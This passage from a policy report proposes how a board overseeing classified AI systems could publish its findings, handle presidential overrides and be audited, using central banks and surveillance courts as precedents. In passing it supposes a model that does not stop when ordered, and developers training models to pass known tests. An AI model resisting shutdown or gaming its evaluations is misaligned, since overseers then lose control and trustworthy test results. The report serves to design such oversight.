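| Spoken disagreements by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |

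The share of opinions that disagreed with Greenspan fell from about 15 per cent to 8 per cent. Easier decisions do not seem to explain the fall, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Swank and colleagues suspect that members moved their real arguments to private conversations before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor beforehand to explain which way he was leaning. That fits the theory, but Greenspan may have made such visits before 1993 too, since nobody transcribed them then either.

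Governors kept voting with the chair after the 1990s, casting only four of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013 (Calomiris 2020). Calomiris also thinks that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

Members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee (FOMC) faced pressure to agree even before transcripts of their meetings were published. Meade (2005) reported in *The FOMC*, a correction to an earlier article, that voting members voiced disagreement about interest rates 11.8 per cent of the time between 1989 and 1997, but dissented in only 7.5 per cent of official votes. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) found in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* that dissenters lost influence at later meetings even between 1966 and 1990, when members thought their words were private.

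### Better preparation and less argument

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. Members who expect their words to be read may prepare more thoroughly, which economists call the discipline effect, but they may also avoid standing out, which is the conformity effect. The researchers used software to sort each speaker's words into 40 topics and examined the committee's two main discussions separately. In the first, members review the economy from prepared notes. In the second, they debate what to do about interest rates.

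After 1993, the average member spoke about 30 per cent more words in the policy debate, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members also quoted far more figures, and the meetings became less like a conversation.

Other things changed at the Fed in those years, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make, so they should react more strongly to publication. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, newcomers cut their questions in the policy debate by about half of the earlier average and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But they brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the review of the economy. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the newcomers' topics at the following meeting.

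Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, but the evidence for conformity is somewhat firmer. When they repeated the analysis around an invented date in 1990, most effects disappeared, but newcomers' use of figures in the economic review still rose by a similar amount, though the rise was not statistically significant. Their measure of influence also shows only that colleagues picked up a topic, not that interest rate decisions improved.

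Members of an AI board might conform more than the Fed's did. Several could be new at once, and some would hope to work for an AI company after their terms ended. A board of five can also settle questions informally. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires most federal boards to record their closed meetings, but only when enough members are present to act for the board. If the quorum were three, any two members could discuss board business without a recording.

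### Matching the delay to the purpose

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, whether it should publish transcripts of its Monetary Policy Committee's meetings. Warsh argued in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014) that the right delay depends on the purpose of publishing. Households and markets need to hear about a decision and the reasons for it immediately. Holding officials to account works better after a few years, when people can see how the decision turned out. Historians can wait longer, as long as someone keeps the records.

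Warsh also listened to recordings of the Bank's two-day meetings. On the first day, members tested theories about the economy and accepted criticism. On the second, most delivered prepared arguments for their intended votes. He thought transcripts could damage the first day's discussion but would do little harm to the second's. The Bank now releases transcripts of its decision meetings after eight years, and The Independent reported that it would also start publishing its minutes on the day of the decision instead of two weeks later.

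For an AI board, delaying publication would protect both technical secrets and members who fear looking foolish. A technical secret about a model may lose most of its value within a year or two, as the model becomes obsolete, but that fear lasts as long as a member's career. Technical findings could therefore often come out sooner than the record of who said what.

An AI board's statute should list what the board must release, because a board that publishes only by custom can stop when its chair changes. Warsh reduced what the Fed says soon after he became its chair this year. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the statement after his first meeting had 132 words, down from 341 in April, and gave no hint of what the Fed might do next. He made the change because he thinks markets rely too heavily on such hints.

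### How secret bodies publish

Since 2015, US law has required the Director of National Intelligence to review every opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable. If the director withholds an opinion on national security grounds, the attorney general must publish an unclassified summary of the legal point. The public can learn how the court interprets the law without learning whom the government is watching. But publication can be slow. In October 2018 the court found fault with the FBI's searches of intercepted messages, and the government released the opinion a year later, after losing an appeal.

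Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has to report yearly on how often agencies used their surveillance powers. The report must also give the number of errors the commissioner learned of, how many were serious, and how many of the people affected were told. The prime minister publishes the report and, after consulting the commissioner, can leave out parts that would harm national security, but must tell Parliament that something is missing. A confidential annex contains details that can't be included in the public version.

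Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency publishes versions of individual reviews after asking the relevant departments what would do harm if released. A Canadian committee of parliamentarians with similar access replaces a removed passage with three asterisks if the text is still clear without it, and otherwise with a short summary in brackets. This is particularly useful because readers can see where the gaps are and roughly what belongs in them.

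### Who decides what to redact

In the United States, the agency that classified a piece of information normally decides whether anyone may publish it. An operator could therefore edit a report that criticises it. The CIA led the redaction of the Senate committee's 2014 summary on interrogation, and the version returned in August had about 15 per cent of its text blacked out. Four months of argument reduced this to about 7 per cent. A small board not led by a senator might have accepted the August version.

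President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbids officials to classify something merely to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. Officials with access can challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but its members come largely from agencies that classify information themselves, and an agency head who loses can appeal to the president. Outsiders can sue under the Freedom of Information Act, although judges usually defer to the government on what would harm national security.

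Congress has a stronger procedure for its own use. Under a 1976 Senate resolution, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose a secret and notify the president, who has five days to object in writing. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The House has a similar rule. In 2018, its intelligence committee used the rule to release a Republican memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Trump approved the release within four days. When the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, he sent it back for changes, and it came out about two weeks later with redactions. Trump was personally involved in the dispute, and a president in that position is a poor judge of which side's secrets are safe to publish.

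The best American precedent for an AI board is the independent board Congress created by law in 1992 to decide which government records on President Kennedy's assassination to release. Its five members were private citizens, most of them historians, and only the president could overrule its decisions on executive branch files. The law also set a deadline in 2017, after which every record would become public unless the president certified that a specific harm outweighed the public interest. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed some releases, so the last large batch did not appear until 2025. But each postponement needed a president's signature, and the number of withheld records kept falling.

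### The dispute over Executive Order 14409

The administration's scheme for testing frontier models has no comparable rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that the government may need to examine powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret, but she objects to how much else is hidden. Companies cannot see the test, and they cannot tell when the 30-day period starts or what happens when it ends. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations.

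De Mooy would make public:

- the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence
- a maximum length for each review, with release as the default when time runs out
- the possible outcomes, from full release to restriction under a named law
- the criteria for early access
- yearly numbers of reviews, with their length and results.

She would also require prompt notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. This matters to people who had no part in the review, such as customers. When an export control order suspended Anthropic's models for 19 days over the summer, customers learned without warning that the government could cut off a supplier's service.

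The order does not explain why the test must be secret, but there are good reasons. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but concedes that an adversary who saw the test could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models to pass, which is why Hassabis wanted unpublished tests too. And a test of hacking ability may use unrepaired software flaws, so publishing it could immediately help criminals.

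These reasons justify keeping the test's contents secret much more than they justify withholding the number of reviews or how long each one took. Hickok points out that secrecy also keeps information from people who defend American networks, including security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure. She doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI for them, which could matter to companies that want to sell abroad.

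Whether to publish thresholds is harder to decide. De Mooy compares them with export controls, which have long stated publicly how powerful a chip or how strong encryption must be before a seller needs a licence. Those controls also show how companies respond to published thresholds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain speeds, including a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second, and the department took a year to close the gap.

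Developers could get around a threshold based on training compute in the same way. They could stop just below it, then improve the model with further training that uses little computing power. De Mooy recognises this and would use such a threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do. A secret threshold is harder to evade, but honest companies can't tell whether they have crossed it, and outsiders can't see when it has become useless, whereas anyone who read the rule could see Nvidia's workaround. An AI board could publish the abilities it tests and the level that triggers a full examination, while keeping the test questions secret and changing them often.

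### A publication schedule

Cleared members of Congress should receive the board's full findings, votes and dissents immediately. The public would have to wait for some of them.

| When | What the board publishes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Test methods, triggers for review, time limits, vacancies, and any restriction on a model the public uses | Experts can criticise the method and customers can plan, without learning how a secret system works |
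| Within a year | Numbers of reviews, outcomes, delays, errors and refusals of access, with a summary of each finding | Congress and voters can still act on the information |
| After five years | Redacted findings, votes by name, written dissents and transcripts of decision meetings | Outsiders can compare each judgment with what happened later, and most of the models will be obsolete |
| Never, unless officials separately declassify it | Model weights, working methods of attack, test questions still in use, and intelligence sources | An enemy could use them directly |

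The five-year rule needs an exception for models still in service, since armed forces often keep equipment for decades. A decision of "never" may not be permanent, because under the 2009 order most classified records of historical value become public after 25 years unless they are exempt.

The schedule leaves out transcripts of the board's exploratory discussions. Following Warsh's distinction, the board would keep ordinary minutes of these discussions and record only the meeting at which members vote. If the board sat in the executive branch, Congress would have to exempt the exploratory sessions from the Sunshine Act. Investigators might want a full recording after an accident, but members who expected to be recorded might raise their doubts only in private conversations that left no record.

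Yearly totals can reveal secrets when the numbers are small. If only two agencies run classified frontier systems and the board reports one failure, each agency knows whether the other failed, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to guess which one did. The board could report ranges, such as one to four failures. American companies already use ranges to report how many secret surveillance orders they receive.

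Even a rough count of the systems the board fails helps outsiders judge it. Suppose it reviews 40 systems a year and a fifth of them have serious faults. At the invented pass rates used earlier, a sound board would fail about nine systems and a compromised one about two. However, outsiders don't know how many systems are faulty, and if only 2 per cent were, the sound board would also fail only about three.

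Planted faults would avoid this problem. Congress's audit office could occasionally give the board a model with a serious fault known only to the auditors, and the board would later publish the share of these faults it caught. Governments test airport security in a similar way. According to results leaked in 2015, undercover testers got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody would want to publish a figure like that while the weakness remained, so the board should have up to a year to improve before publishing its result.

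### Releasing a summary by default

If a summary needs an operator's approval, the operator can delay it indefinitely by never replying. The statute should put the burden on those who want secrecy, as the Kennedy records law did. The board would write an unclassified summary along with each finding, and its security officer would check the summary for secrets. The operator would then have 30 days to object, and the board would publish the summary unless someone signed an objection.

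A senior official would have to sign each objection, which would identify the sentence and describe the harm. The board would publish the rest on time, marking each gap and describing what was missing as far as it safely could. A panel that included retired judges could hear disputes. The president would make the final decision in writing and send a copy to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Objections would lapse after a year unless someone signed them again.

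The main danger is that a busy official misses the deadline and a harmful detail is published. The security officer's check reduces that risk, and the operator could ask once for another 30 days. Officials might also routinely object to everything, so the board should publish how many objections each agency makes.

De Mooy suggests that the government's review scheme should expire if officials repeatedly fail to report on it. That penalty makes sense for an agency that wants to keep its scheme, but it would be dangerous for an independent board, because an operator could get rid of the board by obstructing its reports. If the board's yearly figures are late, the law should instead require that the unfinished figures go to Congress and that the board publicly name the agency that delayed them.

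## Giving elected officials an override

An override is a legal procedure by which elected officials set aside a decision of an insulated agency. It may protect a board, because a government that badly wants a different decision and has no lawful way to make it may instead attack the board by removing its members or cutting its budget. Canada's central bank faced this kind of attack in 1961.

### The Coyne affair

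James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept credit tight in the late 1950s while unemployment was high. Ministers had told Parliament that monetary policy was the Bank's responsibility, so voters who disliked it could not easily tell whom to blame. The government had no clear procedure for ordering a change. With about six months left in Coyne's term, it tried to remove him. The Daily Beast's *James Coyne Rest in Peace* recounts that ministers criticised him over a proposed $13,000 increase in his pension, then introduced a one-sentence bill declaring his post vacant.

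The House of Commons passed the bill. Coyne (1961), in *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada*, told a Senate committee that the dispute was about when a governor should resign early and what conduct could justify forcing one out. According to *A History of the Canadian Dollar*, the Senate sided with him, and he then resigned, treating its decision as a vindication. Siklos (2010), in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, finds the case against Coyne "not proven", although monetary policy was briefly too tight. The government may therefore have had a reasonable complaint about interest rates, although it spent much of the dispute arguing about Coyne's pension.

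Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, took office that July on an understanding that *To the next level* calls "dual responsibility". The Bank would run monetary policy, but the government would have final responsibility for it and could order a change if the two disagreed. Parliament put a procedure for such orders into law in 1967.

Australia had a similar dispute during the Depression. The treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more, but the head of the government-owned central bank refused to lend the money, and the government could not compel him. According to Independent Australia, a royal commission later concluded that the bank should carry out the government's policy in such a dispute.

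### Four central bank clauses

Section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* sets out the most detailed procedure. The treasurer and the bank's board must try to settle their differences. If they fail, the board writes a statement of its position, and the treasurer may ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to sign an order fixing the policy. The treasurer must also tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy. Both houses of parliament then receive the order, the government's reasons and the board's statement, so voters can read both arguments and know whom to hold responsible.

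Under Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister must consult the governor and obtain cabinet approval before issuing a directive to the Bank. The directive must be "in specific terms" and cover a stated period, so a minister can't give the Bank a vague instruction to be more helpful.

The UK Parliament's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), from the Bank of England Act, lets the Treasury give the Bank an order only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Bank's usual objectives do not apply while the order is in force, so nobody can fairly blame it for missing the inflation target.

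The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* lets ministers override the central bank's economic objective by replacing it or adding to it for up to a year. The bank still decides how to meet the new objective, including where to set the interest rate.

| Country | When the government can use it | Who makes the order | What becomes public | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Any unresolved disagreement about the board's policy | Governor-general, on ministers' advice | Order and both sides' statements, within 15 sitting days | No fixed date |
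| Canada | Disagreement about monetary policy | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Directive, immediately | Date stated in the directive |
| Britain | Extreme economic circumstances | Treasury | Order, which goes to Parliament | After 28 days unless both houses approve, and after three months in any case |
| New Zealand | No particular circumstances required | Governor-general, on the finance minister's advice | Order, which the House can cancel | After up to 12 months, but ministers can renew it |

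Australia has never used its clause, and no government in the other three countries appears to have used theirs.

### Why governments leave them alone

In 2023 an independent review recommended repealing Australia's override. The reviewers argued that a government might threaten to use it, that comparable countries had no such power, and that Parliament, not ministers, should settle serious disputes. The bill that followed led to an unusually thorough debate about what an override is for.

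Ian Macfarlane, who ran the Reserve Bank from 1996 to 2006, told a Senate committee that the procedure was so "politically demanding" that governments would use it only in extreme cases. In the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, he describes it as a way to resolve a clash that might come once or twice a century. He expected that without it, a government in a crisis would rush through a worse law. Peter Costello, treasurer for most of those years, also wanted to keep it and thought the duty to put both positions before Parliament was a good restriction. Their agreement is useful evidence because they would have been on opposite sides of any dispute.

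Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, warned that repealing the override could lead ministers to pressure board members privately, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, replied that it was unhealthy to keep setting the government directly against the central bank. A Treasury official added that Japan, Sweden, the United States, the European Union and New Zealand managed without an executive override. New Zealand is a doubtful example because its ministers can change the bank's objective, but the others show that a central bank can be independent without one.

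The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, later offered to keep the power but limit it to emergencies (Johnston, *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*, 2024). That limit did not become law. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* moved one subsection, on keeping the government informed, and left the override as it was. The Greens had wanted the government to use the override to cut interest rates, but the government would not agree (InDaily, *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*, 2024). Ministers declined to take responsibility for the interest rate even though they had the power to do so and needed the Greens' votes.

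However, a central bank may lack independence even if the government never uses its override. A 1946 law let the British Treasury give the Bank of England any directions it thought necessary in the public interest. The Treasury never formally used this power, but chancellors decided interest rates until 1997 because everyone knew the Treasury would win a dispute. An override protects a board only if officials cannot get the same result less publicly.

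Australia's 2024 reform helps with this by stating that board members take no direction from anyone, including the government, except as the law provides. A minister can still telephone a board member, but can lawfully give an order only through the public process. Congress could write the same rule for an AI board and require its members to record every conversation with officials about a pending decision.

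Since *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the members of an executive branch board instead of overriding them, which would be easier and might draw less attention. The statute should therefore state that dismissing members does not lift a restriction on a system or shorten a waiting period. A president who wanted to use the system would still have to sign the override.

### When the override is itself secret

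These clauses discourage misuse because their use is public. A president who overrides a decision about a classified AI system may have good reason to keep the order secret, since publishing it could reveal to an enemy that US forces depend on a model with a known fault. But secrecy would also spare the president most of the political consequences of using the override.

Suppose an official gains 4 from an unjustified override but would lose 10 if people able to impose consequences found out. On average, the official benefits from going ahead if the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent. That chance is 100 per cent if the order is public, but may be close to zero if it is secret.

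New Zealand has dealt with a small version of this problem. Its finance minister can direct the central bank to buy or sell foreign currency, and can delay publishing the direction if publicity would make it harder to carry out. The minister must reconsider the delay at least once a year. If the bank believes the direction conflicts with its economic objective, it can refuse. The minister can then compel it only by changing that objective in a published order, so ministers cannot override the objective in secret.

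An American law could make the same distinction. The president could secretly authorise one system for a short time, but would have to publish any order that suspended testing for a whole class of systems.

A signature on an order that stays secret at least identifies who is responsible, provided the document survives. In December 1985 President Reagan signed an order meant to retroactively approve the CIA's part in an arms shipment to Iran. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, destroyed the signed copy about a year later, as the affair was becoming public. An AI override should therefore have no legal effect until the board has received a copy.

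An expiry date achieves little if the office that issued an order can also renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act, a presidential emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. The clause that lets Britain's government override its central bank is a stronger safeguard because an order lapses within weeks unless Parliament approves it.

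The board could announce within 90 days that the president had used the override, without naming the system or the agency. Publishing the full order years later would help historians, but the official who signed it might have left office by then. Even the limited announcement might help an enemy during a crisis, so the president should be able to postpone it once by giving Congress written reasons.

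### Telling Congress in secret

American law already requires secret notice of covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the decision immediately and produce a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve past actions or anything that would break US law.

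The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice to the "Gang of Eight", the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee.

Congress adopted much of this procedure in 1991 because the earlier rules had failed. Reagan signed another finding on Iran in January 1986 and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the arms sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The 1991 law still lets a president skip advance notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion". President George H. W. Bush refused to accept that this always meant within a few days. An AI statute should set the deadline in hours, though a future president might dispute such a deadline too.

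Members who are notified may also be unable to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, which the administration had disclosed to only a few members. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate or endorse the programme because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. The programme continued after he sent the letter.

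Restricted notice can last for years. The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods in 2002 but did not brief the full Senate intelligence committee until September 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly announced the detention programme. Since 2010, the law has required presidents to reconsider restricted notice of a covert action after 180 days and to give the other committee members a general description of the action.

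Notifying elected officials in secret sometimes changes a decision. In 2004 Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, reportedly objected to a covert plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election, and the administration scaled it back. She heard about it early enough to object, and the administration had reason to care what she thought. But outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because successful objections usually stay secret.

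When the president overrides the board on an AI system, the eight leaders should receive the order and the board's objections together, as Australia's parliament would. Each leader should be able to bring a cleared technical adviser. The full intelligence and armed services committees should also receive notice within 30 days, because their members can hold hearings and press for limits on the programme's funding.

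### What Congress can do once it knows

Congress cannot give those committees a simple vote to cancel the override because of *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions, and the House did so. The Court ruled 7–2 that an action with the effect of a law must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling undermined similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes.

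Congress can still act through a joint resolution, which follows the same path as a bill. It can also set special rules in advance so that opponents cannot delay the vote. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which covers new regulations, 30 senators can force a resolution out of committee if the committee has not acted on it within 20 days. The Senate then debates it for no more than ten hours and decides by simple majority.

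A fast vote does not help much if the president can veto the result. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the administration had approved under an emergency exception to the usual review. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to overturn the vetoes.

The solution is for permission to use an untested system to end automatically after two weeks unless Congress extends it. The president then needs majorities in both chambers to keep the system in use. If permission lasted until Congress forbade it, the president could veto the ban, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto. Automatic expiry complies with *Chadha* because the original law sets the expiry date and any extension goes through the full legislative process.

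Congress could vote on an extension without publishing the details. Its annual intelligence legislation has a public text and a classified schedule of spending that members can read in secure rooms. A resolution could similarly refer to a classified annex that names the system and the permitted use. The public would at least learn that Congress had voted to keep a restricted AI system running, and how each member voted.

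### Using a stopped system in an emergency

Before anyone in Washington can reply, a commander might need a system that has been stopped. American nuclear power rules address a similar problem by letting reactor staff depart from their licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and have no obvious way to do so within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the decision, and the plant must report it to the regulator within an hour.

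A similar exception for AI should cover only systems that were already in service. A unit that loses an air defence system during an attack may have no safe alternative, but a unit can carry on without a new model it has never used. Only the president should be able to put a system into service before the required tests and waiting period are complete.

| Period | Who may authorise use | Conditions |
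|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Senior commander, for a system already in service | Immediate danger to life, with a report to the board and defence secretary within an hour |
| Up to 14 days | President, in a signed order | Copy to the board before use continues, and notice to Congress within 48 hours |
| Up to 90 more days | Congress, by joint resolution | Continued testing and weekly incident reports |
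| After that | No one, unless the system passes or Congress passes another resolution | The operator shuts it down and preserves its records |

Short time limits matter because risk accumulates. If a faulty system has a 0.5 per cent chance each day of causing a serious accident, the chance of one is about 7 per cent over 14 days, 36 per cent over 90 days and 84 per cent over a year. Fourteen days should also be long enough for Congress to vote under special rules, though members might have to return from a recess.

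The president's order should state which fault the board found and how the operator will limit the danger. It could, for example, require an officer to approve each action or cut the model off from other networks. If the fault is that the model does not stop when ordered to, an officer's approval may not be enough, so the operator should also have a tested way to cut power to the model.

Surveillance law offers a precedent for reviewing emergency decisions afterward. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance without a court order but must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance ends, and the government generally cannot use what it collected. This gives officials a reason not to exaggerate the emergency. An AI override could lead to something no court can undo, such as a missile strike, so its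 review needs other consequences to discourage exaggeration.

The board should have the system's logs throughout the emergency and report to the committees within 30 days of the emergency ending. Intelligence committee staff should separately examine whether the threat was real. If an agency repeatedly declared emergencies that turned out to be false, Congress could withdraw the power of that agency's commanders to authorise use. Reviewers should judge officials on what they knew at the time, because even a sensible response to a warning will sometimes prove unnecessary.

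### What courts could review

A president might ignore the procedure and claim authority as commander in chief. The strongest precedent against this is the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. A president who defied a clear statute would be in that position.

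Presidents sometimes win court cases over their refusal to follow a law. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a refusal to follow a law on how passports describe the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem, because the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise and what territory they hold. A president could argue that the choice of weapons during a battle also belongs to the president alone, though that argument would be weaker for a system that had been running for months.

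Courts can review an override only if someone is also able to sue. The steel companies could sue because they had lost control of their mills, but a secret AI override may harm nobody who knows about it. Members of Congress usually cannot sue over a loss of their institutional power, and a federal judge dismissed the Comptroller General's 2002 suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force. By contrast, a company that lost a contract because the board stopped its model could show a financial injury. Courts might therefore hear many complaints that the board was too strict and hardly any that the president had wrongly overridden it.

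Secrecy can end a case even after it reaches court. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold the accident report without showing it to the trial judge. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. Congress should state that a cleared judge may read the override order and the board's finding in private.

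Courts can more readily review whether an override complies with a statute if a cabinet secretary signs it than if the president does. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to review a president's approval of military base closures because the law left the decision to the president's discretion. But voters and members of Congress can hold a president responsible more directly, and that accountability is the main purpose of an override.

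Congress could get some of both benefits by requiring the president to sign the override. The defence secretary would certify that the board has its copy, Congress has received notice and the time limit has not passed. A judge could check that certificate without deciding whether the war required the system. The FISC's judges would be a practical choice because they already handle secrets, and a cleared lawyer could argue against the government. The Constitution may not let them hear a dispute in which no private person was injured, so the automatic end to funding after 14 days should not depend on a court order.

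## What overseers of secret programmes have achieved

A board for classified AI would have little point if oversight conducted in secret never changed what agencies do. Surveillance offers the best evidence on whether it does, because independent bodies have examined it in secret for years and publish some figures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), Britain's judicial commissioners and a Dutch committee rule on requests before agencies act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) and another Dutch committee mainly review what agencies are already doing.

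### How often overseers refuse

The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) decide whether the US government may wiretap or search suspected foreign agents. In the roughly 40 years before 2017, they rejected 21 applications in full or in part, which gave the court a reputation as a rubber stamp, according to The Washington Times (2018). In 2017 alone they rejected 26 in full and 50 in part, though some of that increase probably came from a new way of counting.

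How strict a surveillance court appears depends on whether drafts or final applications are counted. According to a letter to Congress from the Department of Justice (2026), the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, and the court approved them all, modifying eight. But the government must submit a draft at least a week before the final application, and the courts' administrators count the drafts. They recorded 257 drafts in 2025, of which the judges modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely. The judges therefore changed or rejected 39 per cent of the drafts and 3 per cent of the final applications.

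In Britain, a minister or senior official approves most intrusive warrants, and a judicial commissioner, who must have served as a senior judge, then has to agree. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the commissioners' support office, IPCO, records 13 refusals in 2024, eight of them for warrants to hack phones, computers or other equipment. The commissioners also asked for clarification in 93 cases and approved most of these after the applicant explained or revised the request.

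TIB, the Dutch committee that rules in advance, has two members with long experience in the courts and one technical expert. If it finds a minister's permission unlawful, the intelligence services may not go ahead. In 2025 TIB ruled against 206 of 4,615 requests, most often because the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose. The services often wanted to target people or companies that were not under suspicion but might hold information about someone who was. TIB approved nearly 70 per cent of the refused requests after the services narrowed or corrected them.

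| Overseer | Requests counted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| FISC, 2025 | Final applications for electronic surveillance | 0 of 250 |
| FISC, 2025 | Proposed applications, including partial refusals | 18 of 257 (7%) |
| British commissioners, 2024 | Applications they considered | 13 of about 7,200 (0.2%) |
| TIB, 2025 | First decisions | 206 of 4,615 (4.5%) |
| TIB, 2025 | Requests still refused after any revision | 60 of 4,615 (1.3%) |

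On first decisions, TIB looks more than 20 times as strict as the British commissioners. That comparison is almost worthless.

### Why refusal rates mislead

Suppose two overseers each receive 1,000 requests, and neither refuses a justified one. Agencies respect the first, so their lawyers stop most unjustified requests before submitting them. Agencies expect the second to approve nearly anything, so they submit everything.

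| | Respected overseer | Weak overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified requests received | 10 | 50 |
| Unjustified requests refused | 8 | 8 |
| Refusal rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Unjustified requests approved | 2 | 42 |
| Share of unjustified requests caught | 80% | 16% |

The refusal rate is the same, but the weak overseer lets through 21 times as many unjustified requests.

TIB's refusal rate can rise without TIB becoming stricter if the services screen their requests less carefully. The rate rose from 3.6 per cent in 2024 to 4.5 per cent in 2025, partly because the services made more avoidable mistakes, such as leaving out required information. These mistakes accounted for over a quarter of the refusals of the civilian service's requests and about 15 per cent of the military service's. TIB links them partly to the civilian service's decision to do less internal legal checking.

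An audit of approved requests can distinguish between the two overseers. If a second reviewer examined 100 approvals chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one unjustified request would be about 19 per cent for the respected overseer and 99 per cent for the weak one. Auditors could also submit a few deliberately unjustified requests, like the planted faults proposed for testing an AI board. Agencies could report how many requests their own lawyers stopped or narrowed, although they might deliberately write bad drafts to make their screening look better.

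Error counts need similar care, because the totals don't show whether a rise reflects better checking or a real problem. British intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. The largest increase was in MI5's use of bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people of no intelligence interest. IPCO attributes most of those errors to typing mistakes that a stricter internal audit caught. At the National Crime Agency, errors rose from 18 to 47, and IPCO traced some of them to poor training and staff who ignored guidance.

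### What auditors found after approval

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. FISC judges had approved all four surveillance applications, but Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about this and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

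Horowitz then checked whether Page's case was unusual. His team selected 29 other applications and compared them with the files in which FBI agents must document every factual claim. The FBI could not find the files for four. Horowitz reported in March 2020 that the other 25 all had apparent errors or inadequately supported facts, with an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department eventually told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications, but considered only four material. The sample was not random, so it cannot give a reliable error rate for all applications.

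A judge can reject a weak argument, but is unlikely to notice a fact that the FBI has left out. Normally only the government's lawyers appear before the judge, so nobody else is there to point out the omission. A board for AI that ruled only on an operator's paperwork would have the same weakness.

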